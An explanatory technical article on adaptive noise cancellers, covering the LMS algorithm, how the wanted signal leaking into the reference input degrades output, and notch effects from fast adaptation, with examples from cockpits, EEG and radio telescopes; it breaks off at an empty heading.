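# Desired-signal leakage in adaptive noise cancellers, and how far the same fault occurs in learned systems trained on a proxy error

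## How an adaptive noise canceller works

An adaptive noise canceller is an electronic or software system that reduces the noise in a recording by using a second, simultaneous recording, which should contain only the noise. The system passes the second recording through an adjustable filter to estimate the noise in the first, then subtracts that estimate. As it runs, it adjusts the filter to make what remains after the subtraction as weak as possible. Engineers have used the method on speech, heart monitors and the sonar arrays that ships tow.

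Suppose a pilot is speaking over the radio from a loud cockpit. The microphone at the pilot's mouth picks up speech and engine noise together, and a second microphone near the engine picks up the engine. Subtracting one recording from the other would achieve little, because the noise takes a different path to each microphone. It reaches the pilot's mouth later and weaker, with echoes added and some frequencies muffled. The second recording has to go through a filter that imitates those changes before it is subtracted. Nobody knows the right filter in advance, and it may change when the pilot moves.

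Engineers call the pilot's recording the primary input, d. It is the sum of the wanted signal s (the speech) and the noise n. The recording from the second microphone is the reference input, x. The adaptive filter, whose adjustable settings are its weights w, turns x into y, an estimate of n. The output is what remains:

e = d − y = s + n − y

If the estimate is perfect, y equals n and the output e is pure speech. The letter e stands for "error", because the system also uses the output to adjust the filter. It adjusts the filter to make e, the signal the listener hears, as small as it can. The main thing to understand about the design is why this doesn't normally remove the pilot's speech.

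The second microphone can also be placed away from the engine. In *Speech Enhancement Using Multiple Microphones*, a study at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Harrison (1984) attached it to the outside of a fighter pilot's oxygen mask, as little as 3 cm from the microphone inside. The design relied on the mask's rubber to keep most of the speech from reaching the outer microphone and some of the noise from reaching the inner one.

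### Origins, and a different kind of noise cancelling

The adjustment rule is older than the canceller. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his doctoral student Ted Hoff invented it in the autumn of 1959, according to the Computer History Museum. Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers that Learn* (2026) compares it to the children's game of "warmer or colder". Within a year Widrow had used it to train ADALINE, a shoebox-sized machine that implemented a single artificial neuron, so the rule is part of the early history of neural networks as well as of audio.

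Two students built Stanford's first noise canceller in 1965, for a course on adaptive systems, to remove the 60 Hz mains hum from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In 1971 John Kaunitz, another of Bernard Widrow's students, demonstrated a version with 16 weights on speech in a very noisy room, with one microphone at the person speaking and another near the loudspeaker that made the noise. It reduced the noise from almost overwhelming to barely audible. The standard account, "Adaptive Noise Cancelling: Principles and Applications", appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in December 1975. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists Kaunitz among its nine authors.

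Noise-cancelling headphones use a related method, but they cancel the unwanted sound in the air by playing another sound that meets it at the ear. Hawley (1994) describes an early headset of this kind, which Hawley and Elvin Simshauser invented at RCA for use in noisy aircraft. It had a microphone on the outside of the earcap. Elliott and Nelson report systems with as many as 16 loudspeakers and 32 microphones that quieten propeller noise in aircraft cabins and engine noise in cars. The added sound must match the original in both time and space, so the method works mainly at low frequencies. An adaptive noise canceller in the sense used here only subtracts one stream of numbers from another. The cockpit stays just as loud for the pilot, but the person or speech recogniser at the other end of the line receives a less noisy signal.

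### Power, correlation and decibels

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that swing above and below zero. Their average is about zero however loud the sound is, so engineers measure strength by squaring each sample and averaging the squares. The result is the signal's power, written E[s²] for a signal s.

When two signals a and b add up, school algebra gives the power of the sum:

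E[(a + b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] + 2E[ab]

The last term contains the correlation of the two signals, the average of their product. If a and b tend to be positive together and negative together, it is positive. If one tends to go up when the other goes down, it is negative. For two unrelated signals, such as a voice and an engine, the products come out positive about as much as negative and the average is close to zero, so the powers simply add. (Statisticians usually rescale correlation to lie between −1 and 1, but the raw average is enough here.)

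The signal-to-noise ratio, ρ, is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers usually quote it in decibels, ten times its base-10 logarithm, so 10 dB means a ratio of ten, 20 dB means a ratio of a hundred, and a negative figure means the noise is stronger than the signal. In Widrow's patent for a heart monitor that works during electrosurgery, listed on Google Patents as *ECG enhancement by adaptive cancellation of electrosurgical interference*, the ratio at the electrodes on the patient's skin was about −90 dB, so the interference was a billion times as powerful as the heartbeat. Conventional shielding and filtering improved the ratio by roughly 80 dB, and the adaptive canceller added about 30 dB more, enough to bring out the finer parts of the heartbeat's waveform.

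### How the filter adjusts itself

The usual filter keeps the most recent samples of the reference, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results. At sample number k,

y(k) = w₀ x(k) + w₁ x(k − 1) + w₂ x(k − 2) + …

With enough weights, such a sum can imitate a delay, a loss of volume or a set of echoes. The number needed depends on the distance between the microphones. Harrison found that 50 weights were enough across an oxygen mask, while an earlier experiment with widely separated microphones had needed 1,500.

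The rule of Widrow and Hoff, the LMS algorithm (for "least mean squares"), changes every weight after every sample:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + 2μ · e(k) · x(k − i)

Suppose the output e and the reference sample x(k − i) are both positive. Subtracting a little more of that sample would have made the output smaller, so the weight goes up. If their signs differ, the weight goes down. The change is proportional to e, to x(k − i) and to the step size μ, a small constant that sets how fast the filter adapts.

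Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, give the reasoning behind the rule. The average squared error, plotted against the weights, forms a bowl with a single lowest point (except in degenerate cases where the bottom is flat), which can be reached by repeatedly stepping downhill. Measuring the true slope would require an average over all the data, so LMS uses the slope computed from the current sample alone, −2e(k)x(k − i). Each estimate is crude, but the estimates are right on average, and their errors mostly cancel if the steps are small enough.

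The bottom of the bowl is the Wiener solution, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It is the fixed filter with the lowest average squared error for given signal statistics. In matrix form it is w = R⁻¹p, where R holds the correlations of the reference samples with one another and p holds their correlations with the primary input. For a filter with one weight this reduces to

w = E[dx] / E[x²]

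The LMS updates average to zero exactly when the output is uncorrelated with every reference sample in the filter. Until then, part of the output is still predictable from the reference, and the filter keeps adjusting to remove that part, whether it is noise or speech.

Speech does make the adjustment erratic. Once the filter has removed most of the noise, the output is mostly the pilot's voice, so most of each change to the weights comes from whatever the pilot happens to be saying. This part averages out only over many samples, which is a reason to keep μ small. Widrow and Lehr say that, for stability, μ must lie between zero and one divided by the total power of the reference samples in the filter. Within that range, a larger μ makes adaptation faster but the weights more jittery. Widrow, Duvall and colleagues point out in *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas* (1982) that,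 strictly, the filter attains the Wiener solution only in the limit where the speed of adaptation goes to zero.

In Harrison's tests, a subject wore a regulation Air Force mask in a small, partly soundproofed room while a loudspeaker supplied the noise. Harrison set the step size so that jitter raised the average squared error by 5% over its minimum, and with 100 weights LMS then needed about 120 milliseconds to settle. Recursive least squares needed only about 20 milliseconds, but it takes more computation, and its workload grows with the square of the number of weights. With LMS the signal-to-noise ratio improved by an average of 9.3 dB for 25 weights, 11.0 dB for 50 and 11.9 dB for 100, so a filter with only 25 weights gave most of the benefit. The improvement hardly depended on how noisy the original recording was. These figures come from a filter that adapted only during pauses in speech,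 a precaution Harrison took because the outer microphone could pick up some of the pilot's voice.

### The 1975 argument

The rule makes the total output as weak as possible, speech included. The 1975 paper's central argument explains why the speech survives. It assumes that all the signals average to zero, that their statistics are steady, and that the speech s is uncorrelated with both the noise n and the reference x. Start from the output,

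e = s + n − y

and square both sides, treating n − y as one quantity:

e² = s² + (n − y)² + 2s(n − y)

Then take averages:

E[e²] = E[s²] + E[(n − y)²] + 2E[s(n − y)]

The left side is the output power. The right side contains the power of the speech, the power of the residual noise (the noise the filter failed to remove), and a cross term equal to twice the correlation between the speech and the residual noise.

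By assumption the speech is uncorrelated with n. It is also uncorrelated with y, because y is only a weighted sum of reference samples, and the speech is uncorrelated with every one of those. (This step treats the weights as fixed. In a running canceller they respond to past output, and past output contains speech, so it holds well only when adaptation is slow.) The cross term is therefore zero, which leaves

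E[e²] = E[s²] + E[(n − y)²]

The filter's weights do not affect E[s²], because the speech enters through the primary input. Any change in the weights that lowers the output power therefore lowers the residual noise power by the same amount. The lowest possible output power is E[s²], reached when y = n and the output is only the speech.

Rearranging the first equation gives e − s = n − y, so the difference between the output and the true speech equals the residual noise. A filter that minimises the residual noise therefore minimises this difference too, and its output is the best least-squares estimate of the speech that the filter can produce from these two inputs.

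In machine learning terms, the filter's training target is the whole primary input, speech and noise together, and matching any part of it lowers the error. The filter can reproduce only the noise, because the reference signal it works from contains no speech, so the speech is not cancelled.

The same algebra applies when the reference is useless. If x is uncorrelated with everything in the primary input, then E[e²] = E[d²] + E[y²], which is smallest when y = 0. The best filter then passes nothing, and the primary input comes through unchanged. Real cockpits lie somewhere between this case and the ideal one. Harrison used a single loudspeaker and warned that the results would not carry over directly to an aircraft, where noise comes from many sources at once. A later conference paper, *Adaptive noise reduction in aircraft communication systems*, supports this warning. It reports that cancellation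 was less effective in more realistic simulations, and that one of the main reasons was that the noise was diffuse, meaning it arrived from many directions. In a diffuse field, even nearby microphones pick up partly unrelated noise, and no linear filter can remove the unrelated part. The remaining noise is disappointing but fairly benign, because the filter doesn't remove speech.

### Output power as a proxy error

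The engineer wants to minimise the residual noise, E[(n − y)²], but a working canceller cannot measure it. Measuring it would require a separate copy of n or s, and either one would make the canceller unnecessary. Harrison could calculate the true improvement only because the speech and noise were recorded separately and then mixed by computer. In flight, the speech and noise arrive already mixed, so the system minimises the output power instead. Output power is therefore a proxy error, a measurable quantity used in place of the error the engineer cares about.

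This proxy is more closely related to its target than many are. As long as the cross term is zero, the two differ by a constant and have their minimum at the same weights. When the cross term isn't zero, the minima are no longer guaranteed to coincide, as a small made-up example shows. The speech has power 1, the reference has power 4, and the noise in the primary input is exactly half the reference, n = 0.5x. The filter has a single weight, so its correct value is 0.5. The table gives the output power for several weights, first with speech and reference uncorrelated and then with a mild correlation, E[sx] = 0.4 (a correlation coefficient of 0.2).

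| Weight | Residual noise power | Output power, no correlation | Output power, mild correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Without correlation between the speech and the reference, the output power is always the residual noise power plus 1, and both are lowest at a filter setting of 0.5. With correlation, the output power is lowest at 0.6, where the output is s − 0.1x. The filter now subtracts more of the reference than the noise accounts for, and the excess lowers the output power by cancelling the part of the speech that resembles the reference. The output power falls to 0.96, below the clean speech's power of 1. LMS would settle at 0.6 even when working perfectly, because it minimizes output power.

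The cross term is 2E[sn] − 2E[sy]. The first part does not depend on the weights, so it changes the canceller's output power by the same amount at every setting and does not move the minimum. Only the second part, which depends on the correlation between the speech and the filter's output, can pull the weights away from the correct setting. The canceller's output power cannot be used to detect this error, because it can fall through the loss of either noise or speech. Such a correlation arises most directly when the second microphone picks up the pilot's voice.

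## What happens when the reference input carries the wanted signal

When the wanted signal gets into the reference input, engineers call it leakage or crosstalk. (This is unrelated to the "leakage factor" of the leaky LMS algorithm, a variant of the adjustment rule.) Leakage is hard to avoid because the two sensors usually have to be close together. A reference microphone far from the pilot picks up less speech, but the noise there has less in common with the noise at the pilot's mouth, so the filter can cancel less noise.

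Leakage puts the same voice in both recordings, so the speech is correlated with the reference even if the voice and the engine are unrelated. The 1975 argument then no longer holds.

### A canceller with one weight

A model with a single weight is enough to show how much damage leakage does. Let S be the average power of the speech and N the average power of the noise. Both microphones pick up the noise equally. The second one also picks up the speech, scaled by a factor a:

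d = s + n

x = a s + n

If a is 0 there is no leakage. If a is 0.5, the speech reaches the second microphone at half its amplitude, which is a quarter of its power. The output is

e = d − wx = (1 − aw)s + (1 − w)n

The brackets are the gains of the speech and the noise, the numbers by which the canceller multiplies their amplitudes. A weight of 1 removes the noise completely. A weight of 1/a removes the speech completely. Since speech and noise are unrelated, their powers add, and the filter minimises

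E[e²] = (1 − aw)²S + (1 − w)²N

The Wiener solution for one weight is E[dx]/E[x²], which here is

w = (aS + N) / (a²S + N)

This weight is an average of 1 and 1/a, in which 1 counts in proportion to the noise power in the reference and 1/a in proportion to the speech power. It is close to 1 when the reference is mostly noise and close to 1/a when the reference is mostly speech, in which case the filter cancels the speech.

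Putting this weight back into the two gains gives

speech gain = N(1 − a) / (a²S + N)

noise gain = −aS(1 − a) / (a²S + N)

For a between 0 and 1 the noise gain is negative, because the filter subtracts more noise than the primary input contains and the excess comes out upside down. To get the signal-to-noise ratio at the output, square each gain, multiply by S or N, and divide. Nearly everything cancels:

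ρ_out = N / (a²S) = 1/ρ_ref

The signal-to-noise ratio at the output is the reciprocal of the ratio at the reference input. (The exception is a = 1, where the two microphones record exactly the same thing and the output is silence.)

A shorter route to the same formula explains why the primary input doesn't appear in it. The best filter leaves an output that is uncorrelated with the reference. Output and reference are both mixtures of the same speech and the same noise, so their correlation is zero only if

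(speech gain) × aS + (noise gain) × N = 0

This fixes the output's signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the primary microphone recorded. The primary input determines only how loud the output is, so a better primary microphone, closer to the pilot's mouth, would not improve that ratio.

### Lower output power, worse recording

Suppose the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise and half its amplitude leaks, so that S = 10, N = 1 and a = 0.5. The table shows the output at four settings of the weight.

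| Weight | Speech gain | Noise gain | Output power | Output signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cancelling) | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 (removes all noise) | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | no noise left |
| 1.71 (lowest power) | 0.14 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| 2 (removes all speech) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A weight of 1 removes all the noise but also halves the amplitude of the speech. The remaining power of 2.5 is all speech, so in this simple model the listener can correct the loss by turning up the volume.

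The filter raises the weight past the point where the noise cancels. This lets some inverted noise back in, but at first it removes more speech power than it adds noise power, so total output power keeps falling until the weight reaches 1.71. At that weight, the speech has lost 98% of its power and the noise is back to about half its original power. The speech-to-noise power ratio is 0.4 in the output, compared with 10 in the original recording.

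The output power falls from 11 to 0.71. LMS usually starts from a weight of zero, so the weight passes close to its ideal value on the way to 1.71. Stopping LMS early would therefore give a better recording than letting it converge.

The same formulas give a very different result when the noise is loud and the leak is small. Take S = 1, N = 10 and a = 0.1. The reference then contains a thousand times as much noise power as speech power, and the best weight is 1.009, very close to the value of 1 that would cancel the noise completely. The speech keeps 0.90 of its amplitude, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.1 to 1,000, an improvement of 40 dB. Nearly all of the speech loss would occur even with a weight of exactly 1, because the canceller subtracts the leaked speech along with the noise.

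### The same result at each frequency

Real leakage is more complicated than a single factor a. The voice reaches the second microphone late, with echoes, and with some frequencies weaker than others. The 1975 paper therefore worked out the result separately for each frequency, and Singh (2010), in *Adaptive Noise Cancellation in Sinusoidal Signal using Wiener Filter*, goes through the same steps. Let J describe what happens to the speech on its way to the reference input, and H what happens to the noise. Both are complex numbers, which record a change of strength and a shift in timing together. If S and N now stand for the power of speech and noise at one frequency, the best filter at that frequency is

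W = (S J′ + N H′) / (S|J|² + N|H|²)

where the dash marks the complex conjugate (the same change of strength with the opposite shift in timing). With H = 1 and J = a, this is the one-weight formula again. The conclusion also carries over: at every frequency, the signal-to-noise ratio at the output is one divided by the ratio at the reference input.

The derivation also gives a measure of distortion, D. This is the power of the speech that reaches the output by way of the filter, divided by the power of the speech in the primary input. In symbols it is |JW|². When the leak is small, W is close to 1/H, and then

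D ≈ |J/H|² = ρ_ref / ρ_pri

The 1975 paper applied these formulas to an antenna system with a ρ_ref of 1/20 and a ρ_pri of 1, meaning that the wanted signal and the interference were equally strong at the primary input. The predicted output ratio was 20, with a distortion of about 5%.

That figure is a ratio of powers, and a component with 5% of the signal's power has 22% of its amplitude. The full formula for one weight gives an output with 74% of the signal's original amplitude if the leaked copy is exactly in step with the original, and 117% if it is inverted, so leakage can make the wanted signal louder or quieter. With a real voice, the timing shift varies with frequency, so some parts of the speech come out too strong and others too weak. The listener hears this as a change of tone, which turning up the volume doesn't correct.

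For a small leak, Singh also approximates the remaining noise power as the original noise power multiplied by both ρ_ref and ρ_pri. Both ratios matter because speech shifts the filter away from the correct setting only if it is strong in both recordings. If the primary input is mostly noise, cancelling noise is the best way to reduce its power, so the filter settles close to the correct setting.

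A high overall ratio of noise to voice in the reference can hide a problem at individual frequencies. An engine might be very loud at low frequencies and almost silent at some higher ones. At those higher frequencies, even a faint trace of the voice can exceed the noise in the reference, and the filter will remove speech where there was hardly any noise to cancel.

These formulas describe an ideal filter, with unlimited weights and access to future samples as well as past ones. A filter with 50 or 100 weights can't set its response at each frequency independently, so the formulas describe it only approximately.

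### How much leakage is too much

Widrow and his co-authors concluded in 1975 that a canceller remains useful when a small amount of the wanted signal leaks into the reference. Sugiyama treats this leakage, or crosstalk, as a more serious problem. In *Low Distortion Noise Cancellers*, he names it as one of the two main reasons cancellers distort speech. The other is that speech disturbs the filter's adjustment, even when the reference is clean. Sugiyama says that in real installations the second microphone often picks up speech as well as noise.

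Both judgements follow from the same formula. In the next table, the leak stays at a = 0.1, so the speech always reaches the second microphone at a tenth of its amplitude. Only the loudness of the speech relative to the noise changes.

| Ratio in the primary input | Ratio at the output | Change | Speech gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB better | 0.90 |
| 0 dB | 20 dB | 20 dB better | 0.89 |
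| 10 dB | 10 dB | none | 0.82 |
| 20 dB | 0 dB | 20 dB worse | 0.45 |

Each 10 dB increase in the speech level at the primary input lowers the speech-to-noise ratio at the output by 10 dB. The canceller improves the ratio only if ρ_pri × ρ_ref is less than 1, which in this model requires ρ_pri to be less than 1/a. For a leak of one tenth, the limit is a ratio of 10. The earlier example had a leak of one half, so the limit was 2, and the recording exceeded it with a ratio of 10.

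The size of the leak alone doesn't determine whether a canceller is safe to use, because the harm depends on how loud the wanted signal is in the reference compared with the noise there. That ratio changes from minute to minute. With the same microphones in the same places, a canceller that works very well at full throttle could damage the pilot's speech when the engine idles. It would also do more damage if the pilot spoke louder.

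In Widrow's antenna example, the reference contained twenty times as much interference as signal, so the method looked robust. Sugiyama worked on speech, including speech recognition for a robot at the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi, Japan. A person talking to a robot at close range can easily be louder than the background noise at both its microphones.

Sugiyama also considers the case where the filter finds exactly the right setting for the noise. The output is then the speech minus a filtered copy of the leaked speech. Because the filter combines present and past samples, that copy depends on what the person said a moment earlier, and the listener hears the speech with an inverted echo. Harrison's precaution of adapting only during pauses keeps the speech from shifting the weights to the wrong setting, but it can't remove this echo. In the one-weight model, the right setting for the noise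 is a weight of 1, which removed all the noise but also half of the speech.

### Leakage between electrodes on the scalp

James, Hagan and colleagues (1997), in *Multireference Adaptive Noise Canceling Applied to the EEG*, tried the method where leakage was unavoidable. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The wanted signals were the brief spikes that help doctors diagnose epilepsy, and the noise was the brain's ordinary background activity. The group used the channel with the largest spikes as the primary input and other channels as references. A spike often appears at several electrodes at once, so the references also contained some of the wanted signal.

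Distant electrodes picked up less of the spike, but their background activity also matched the primary channel's less well. The group compared the three nearest channels, the four furthest and all of them together, using recordings from six patients with ten spikes each. The choice of channels made little difference, although the group had expected it to matter most. With all the channels, an ordinary linear canceller raised the signal-to-noise ratio by an average of 76%, and a small neural network raised it by 121%. The canceller did least well for a patient whose spikes were spread widely over the scalp, the worst case for leakage, but the improvement was still substantial.

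This is fair evidence that a canceller can still work with a moderate leak. We can infer less from it about distortion, because the group scored each spike by dividing its height by the typical size of the background around it. If the canceller halved a spike and cut the background to a quarter, the score would double. That score is good enough for finding spikes, but the group wanted a later stage to classify them as epileptic or not, and a change of shape might affect that classification.

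### Radio telescopes and the Westerbork canceller

Radio astronomers have tried adaptive cancelling against broadcasts and other man-made signals. *An Adaptive Interference Canceling Receiver for Radio Astronomy* (Bradley, Wilson and colleagues, 1996) describes a receiver intended to search for a form of carbon-60 with hydrogen attached, whose predicted radio emission falls between 90 and 100 MHz, in the middle of the FM band. FM stations filled nearly all of that band even at the remote observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. The receiver used the telescope's dish as the primary input and a small antenna sensitive in all directions as the reference.

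Like other work, *Alternative Adaptive Filter Structures for Improved Radio Frequency Interference Cancellation* (2010) assumes that the astronomical signal does not contribute to the reference. It calls this assumption often quite reasonable, since the signals from space are weak and the reference antennas are not aimed at their source. It adds that any leak would reduce both the telescope's sensitivity and the purity of the astronomical data.

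Baan, Fridman and Millenaar (2004) included the leakage in their equations in *Radio Frequency Interference Mitigation at the Westerbork Synthesis Radio Telescope*. For the textbook case, they derived the same reciprocal formula and called the effect "power inversion", meaning that the weaker the wanted signal, the better the canceller suppresses the interference.

They also considered the electronic noise that each receiver adds, which the textbook case leaves out. The filter can't cancel the primary receiver's noise, and it passes on some of the reference receiver's noise. The output ratio therefore stays finite even without leakage, although the reciprocal formula puts no limit on it. If the reference contains none of the wanted signal, the two receivers are equally noisy and strong interference reaches both equally, the output has about twice as much noise as a telescope without interference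 would have. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the added noise falls to at most 10% if the interference-to-noise ratio is 10 dB higher in the reference than in the primary input.

Baan and colleagues then compared a clean reference with one into which a quarter of the signal's amplitude leaked. The leak made the canceller less effective, but they found it could still be much better than no cancelling. Their formulas also show that the canceller removes part of the source. A faint source hardly affects the filter, so when the interference is strong and equal in both inputs, the best weight stays close to 1, and the canceller removes about a quarter of the source's amplitude, or 44% of its power. An astronomer measuring the source's brightness would have to correct for this loss, even though the cleaned signal looked much better than the original.

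Westerbork, in the Netherlands, has 14 dishes in a line, 144 metres apart, and there was no room for separate reference antennas near the focus of each dish. The design instead uses the differences between neighbouring dishes' signals as its reference input. It delays the signals so that the waves from the astronomical source line up, then subtracts one dish's signal from the next. The source is the same in both, so it cancels. Interference arrives from a different direction and does not line up, so some of it survives the subtraction.

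Subtracting one dish's signal from another's removes the wanted signal from the reference, as long as the delays are right and the dishes respond equally. Computers calculate the delays in advance from the positions of the source and the dishes. Baan and colleagues relied on this geometry and did not report separately testing how much of the source remained in the reference. If one dish were 5% more sensitive than its neighbour, about 5% of the source's amplitude would remain in the difference between them.

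In January 2003, researchers observed the radio source 3C48 for about two hours at 337 MHz, with interference suppression on for one pair of dishes and off for another pair the same distance apart. The suppression weakened the intermittent interference by about 20 dB. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the canceller, because the system also detected bursts of interference and cut them out of the data. In December 2003 they repeated the comparison on another source, 3C286, using two receiving bands tuned to the same frequency, with suppression in only one. Suppression again produced a clear improvement. Neither trial shows how well the canceller preserves the source's signal when some of it leaks into the reference input.

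*Coherent Time-Domain Canceling of Interference for Radio Astronomy* (2022) reported that no major radio telescope regularly used this kind of cancelling.

### Checking the reference in recent audio work

Earphones have made the two-microphone arrangement common again. *EarResp-ANS* (2026) estimates breathing rate from a microphone inside the ear canal and uses a second microphone on the outside of the earphone as the reference. It assumes that the background noise is uncorrelated with the wanted signal inside the ear. That is plausible for breathing and traffic, but the canceller also needs a reference that contains no breathing. If the person breathes loudly enough for the outer microphone to pick it up, the reference fails this requirement even when the breathing and the traffic are uncorrelated.

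Erkek and Ozcan (2026), in *Reference-Based Recursive Least-Squares Mitigation of Real Interference in Stereo Audio Recordings*, tested a canceller on real train noise. They used three 74-second stereo recordings of an audio programme with a train passing, each paired with a separate stereo recording of the train. Their filter used recursive least squares, with 30 weights for each of the two reference channels, and a second filter then removed frequencies above about 3 kHz.

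Erkek and Ozcan checked the reference by comparing it with the noisy recording. The two rose and fell in loudness together, and their correlation peaked sharply when the recordings were aligned to within three samples. They took this as evidence that both recordings contained the same train, which is probably right. But a programme that leaked into the reference could also produce a peak, so the check does not show that the recordings share only noise. The assumption that the reference contained no programme came from the university workshop exercise that supplied the recordings.

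Their two measures of success, a lower correlation with the reference and a quieter output, have the same weakness. Processing reduced the correlation between the recordings and the reference, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, from between 0.386 and 0.832 to between 0.011 and 0.016. It also made the output 1.8 to 4.8 dB quieter than the input. But a well-adjusted filter always leaves an output that is nearly uncorrelated with the reference, whether it removes noise or the wanted signal. In the earlier example with a leak of one half, the canceller destroys nearly all of the speech, yet it would score better than the train recordings on both measures, because the correlation falls from 0.97 to zero and the output becomes 12 dB quieter.

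Erkek and Ozcan had no clean copy of the programme, so they did not claim to have improved the true signal-to-noise ratio. They warn that the canceller may remove wanted sound if the programme leaks into the reference. They recommend repeating the test with a separately recorded programme mixed with real train noise at known levels, so that an engineer could measure directly how much of the programme the canceller removes.

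## How fast adaptation removes signal even when the reference is clean

A canceller can lose part of the wanted signal even when none of it reaches the second microphone. The cause lies in the adjustment rule. LMS changes each weight by 2μ · e(k) · x(k − i), and the output e contains the speech as well as the remaining noise. Each change therefore has two parts:

2μ · (n − y) · x(k − i) + 2μ · s · x(k − i)

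The first part corrects the filter. The second is a push from the speech, and these pushes average out only over many samples.

With a large step size, the filter's weights reflect only the last few dozen samples. Over so few samples, the speech and the reference nearly always have some correlation by chance. The filter adapts to that correlation and subtracts part of the speech.

The rule also determines exactly what the filter subtracts. If the weights start at zero, each weight is the sum of all its changes so far. Multiplying the weights by the current reference samples gives

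y(k) = 2μ · Σ e(m) · R(m, k), summed over all earlier samples m

Here R(m, k) is the sum of the products of each reference sample in the filter at time m and the sample in the same position at time k. The estimate y is therefore a weighted sum of the canceller's own past outputs, with the most weight on outputs from times when the reference resembled the current one.

If the noise is a hiss, each sample is unrelated to the last, so R is small and irregular, and the past speech comes back as a little extra noise. A steady tone, which is the easiest case to work out, repeats exactly, so R is large and regular, and y can reproduce part of the speech.

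### A pure tone as the reference

Suppose the noise is the steady whine of a turbine, and the reference is a pure tone with frequency f₀ and amplitude C. The filter then needs only two weights, one that multiplies the tone and one that multiplies a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The filter adds the two results, so it can produce the tone at any amplitude and phase by adjusting the weights.

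At sample k the two reference values are C cos(θk) and C sin(θk), where θ = 2πf₀/F is the angle the tone advances per sample and F is the number of samples per second. The comparison R then becomes

R(m, k) = C² [cos(θm) cos(θk) + sin(θm) sin(θk)] = C² cos(θ(k − m))

The factor multiplying sample m of the canceller's past output depends only on how long ago that sample occurred. The filter's estimate is therefore a fixed weighted sum of past outputs, even though the filter's own weights keep changing. Widrow and colleagues write that this was a surprise, because an adaptive filter is inherently nonlinear and time-varying.

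Since e = d − y, the whole path from primary input to output also behaves like a fixed filter. Its response is

H(z) = (z² − 2z cos θ + 1) / (z² − 2(1 − μC²) z cos θ + 1 − 2μC²)

To find the gain at a frequency f, set z to the complex number of size 1 and angle 2πf/F. At the tone's own frequency the top line is zero, so nothing gets through. Farther away, the top and bottom lines are nearly equal and the gain is close to 1. Engineers call this a notch filter. Between the two points where half the power gets through, its width is approximately

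bandwidth = μC²F/π Hz

The notch removes the whine and any speech at neighbouring frequencies. Narrowing it slows adaptation, because the output power settles with a time constant of 1/(2μC²F) seconds, and the bandwidth is 1/(2π) divided by that time constant. The table shows this trade-off for a tone of amplitude 1 sampled 8,000 times a second.

| Step size | Time constant | Width of notch |
|---|---|---|
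| 0.0001 | 625 ms | 0.25 Hz |
| 0.001 | 63 ms | 2.5 Hz |
| 0.01 | 6.3 ms | 25 Hz |

A listener would probably never notice a gap of 2.5 Hz. A deep voice has harmonics about 100 Hz apart, so a gap of 25 Hz could remove most of any harmonic that came close to the whine.

More weights widen the notch, because its width depends on the total power of the reference samples in the filter. At the same step size, 50 weights give a notch about 25 times as wide as two weights. Hearn, Shensa and Whaley (1978), in *Experimental Performance Measurements of Adaptive Noise Canceller (ANC)*, tested this on hardware for the US Navy, using a tone of about 225 Hz and filters of 32 to 1,024 weights. The width grew with the step size and the number of weights, closely matching the theory. When they removed the tone from the primary input, leaving only noise unrelated to the reference, the notch was just as wide.

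### Why the Wiener solution does not predict the notch

If one component of the pilot's voice is at 1,010 Hz and the whine is at 1,000 Hz, the two drift in and out of phase ten times a second, so their product averages to zero. A fixed linear filter cannot turn a 1,000 Hz tone into a 1,010 Hz tone, so the Wiener solution leaves the voice component alone.

A filter with moving weights can turn a 1,000 Hz reference into a 1,010 Hz output. It does this if its two weights swing up and down ten times a second, a quarter of a cycle apart. The voice pushes the weights in this same pattern, because each push is the product of the 1,010 Hz voice and the 1,000 Hz reference. Widrow and colleagues describe the weights as "tumbling" at the difference frequency, while the filter acts as a modulator that converts the reference frequency into the frequency of the primary input.

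In the example above, the canceller removes about 62% of this voice component's power with a step size of 0.01, but less than 2% with a step size of 0.001.

The 1975 argument fails here because it treats the weights as fixed. Once the weights follow the speech, the estimate y contains some of it, so y and s are correlated even though x and s are not. The output power can then fall below the power of the clean speech, which could not happen with a fixed filter and this reference. Hearn and colleagues remark that one might even question what "convergence" of the weights means when the input is a tone.

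John Glover analysed the notch in a dissertation, and Widrow and colleagues presented the result in their 1975 paper. In *Adaptive noise canceling applied to sinusoidal interferences* (1977), Glover treated the notch as an advantage. When the reference contains several tones, the canceller forms a notch at each one and moves it if the tone's frequency changes, so the engineer doesn't have to measure the frequencies. This works well for removing mains hum, provided the notches stay narrow.

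Later work tested how general the result is. Bershad and Feintuch (1995), in *Non-Wiener solutions for the LMS algorithm*, solved the equations for a filter with any number of weights and again found a fixed linear relationship between the primary input and the filter's output. Shensa (1980), in *Non-Wiener solutions of the adaptive noise canceller with a noisy reference*, added white noise to the tone in the reference. The relationship was then no longer fixed, because the depth of the notch also depended on what was in the primary input, so the formula for H applies only when the reference is a pure tone.

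LMS can also improve on the Wiener solution in a useful way. An equaliser is a filter that undoes the distortion a signal suffers on its way to a receiver. According to *Non-Wiener Effects in Narrowband Interference Mitigation Using Adaptive Transversal Equalizers* (2007), an equaliser that adapts by LMS in the presence of narrowband interference can have a significantly lower average squared error than the best fixed filter. This error is the difference between the equaliser's output and the transmitted data, so lowering it improves reception. In a noise canceller, the error includes the speech, so LMS can improve on a fixed filter's error by removing some of the speech.

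### The 1982 experiments

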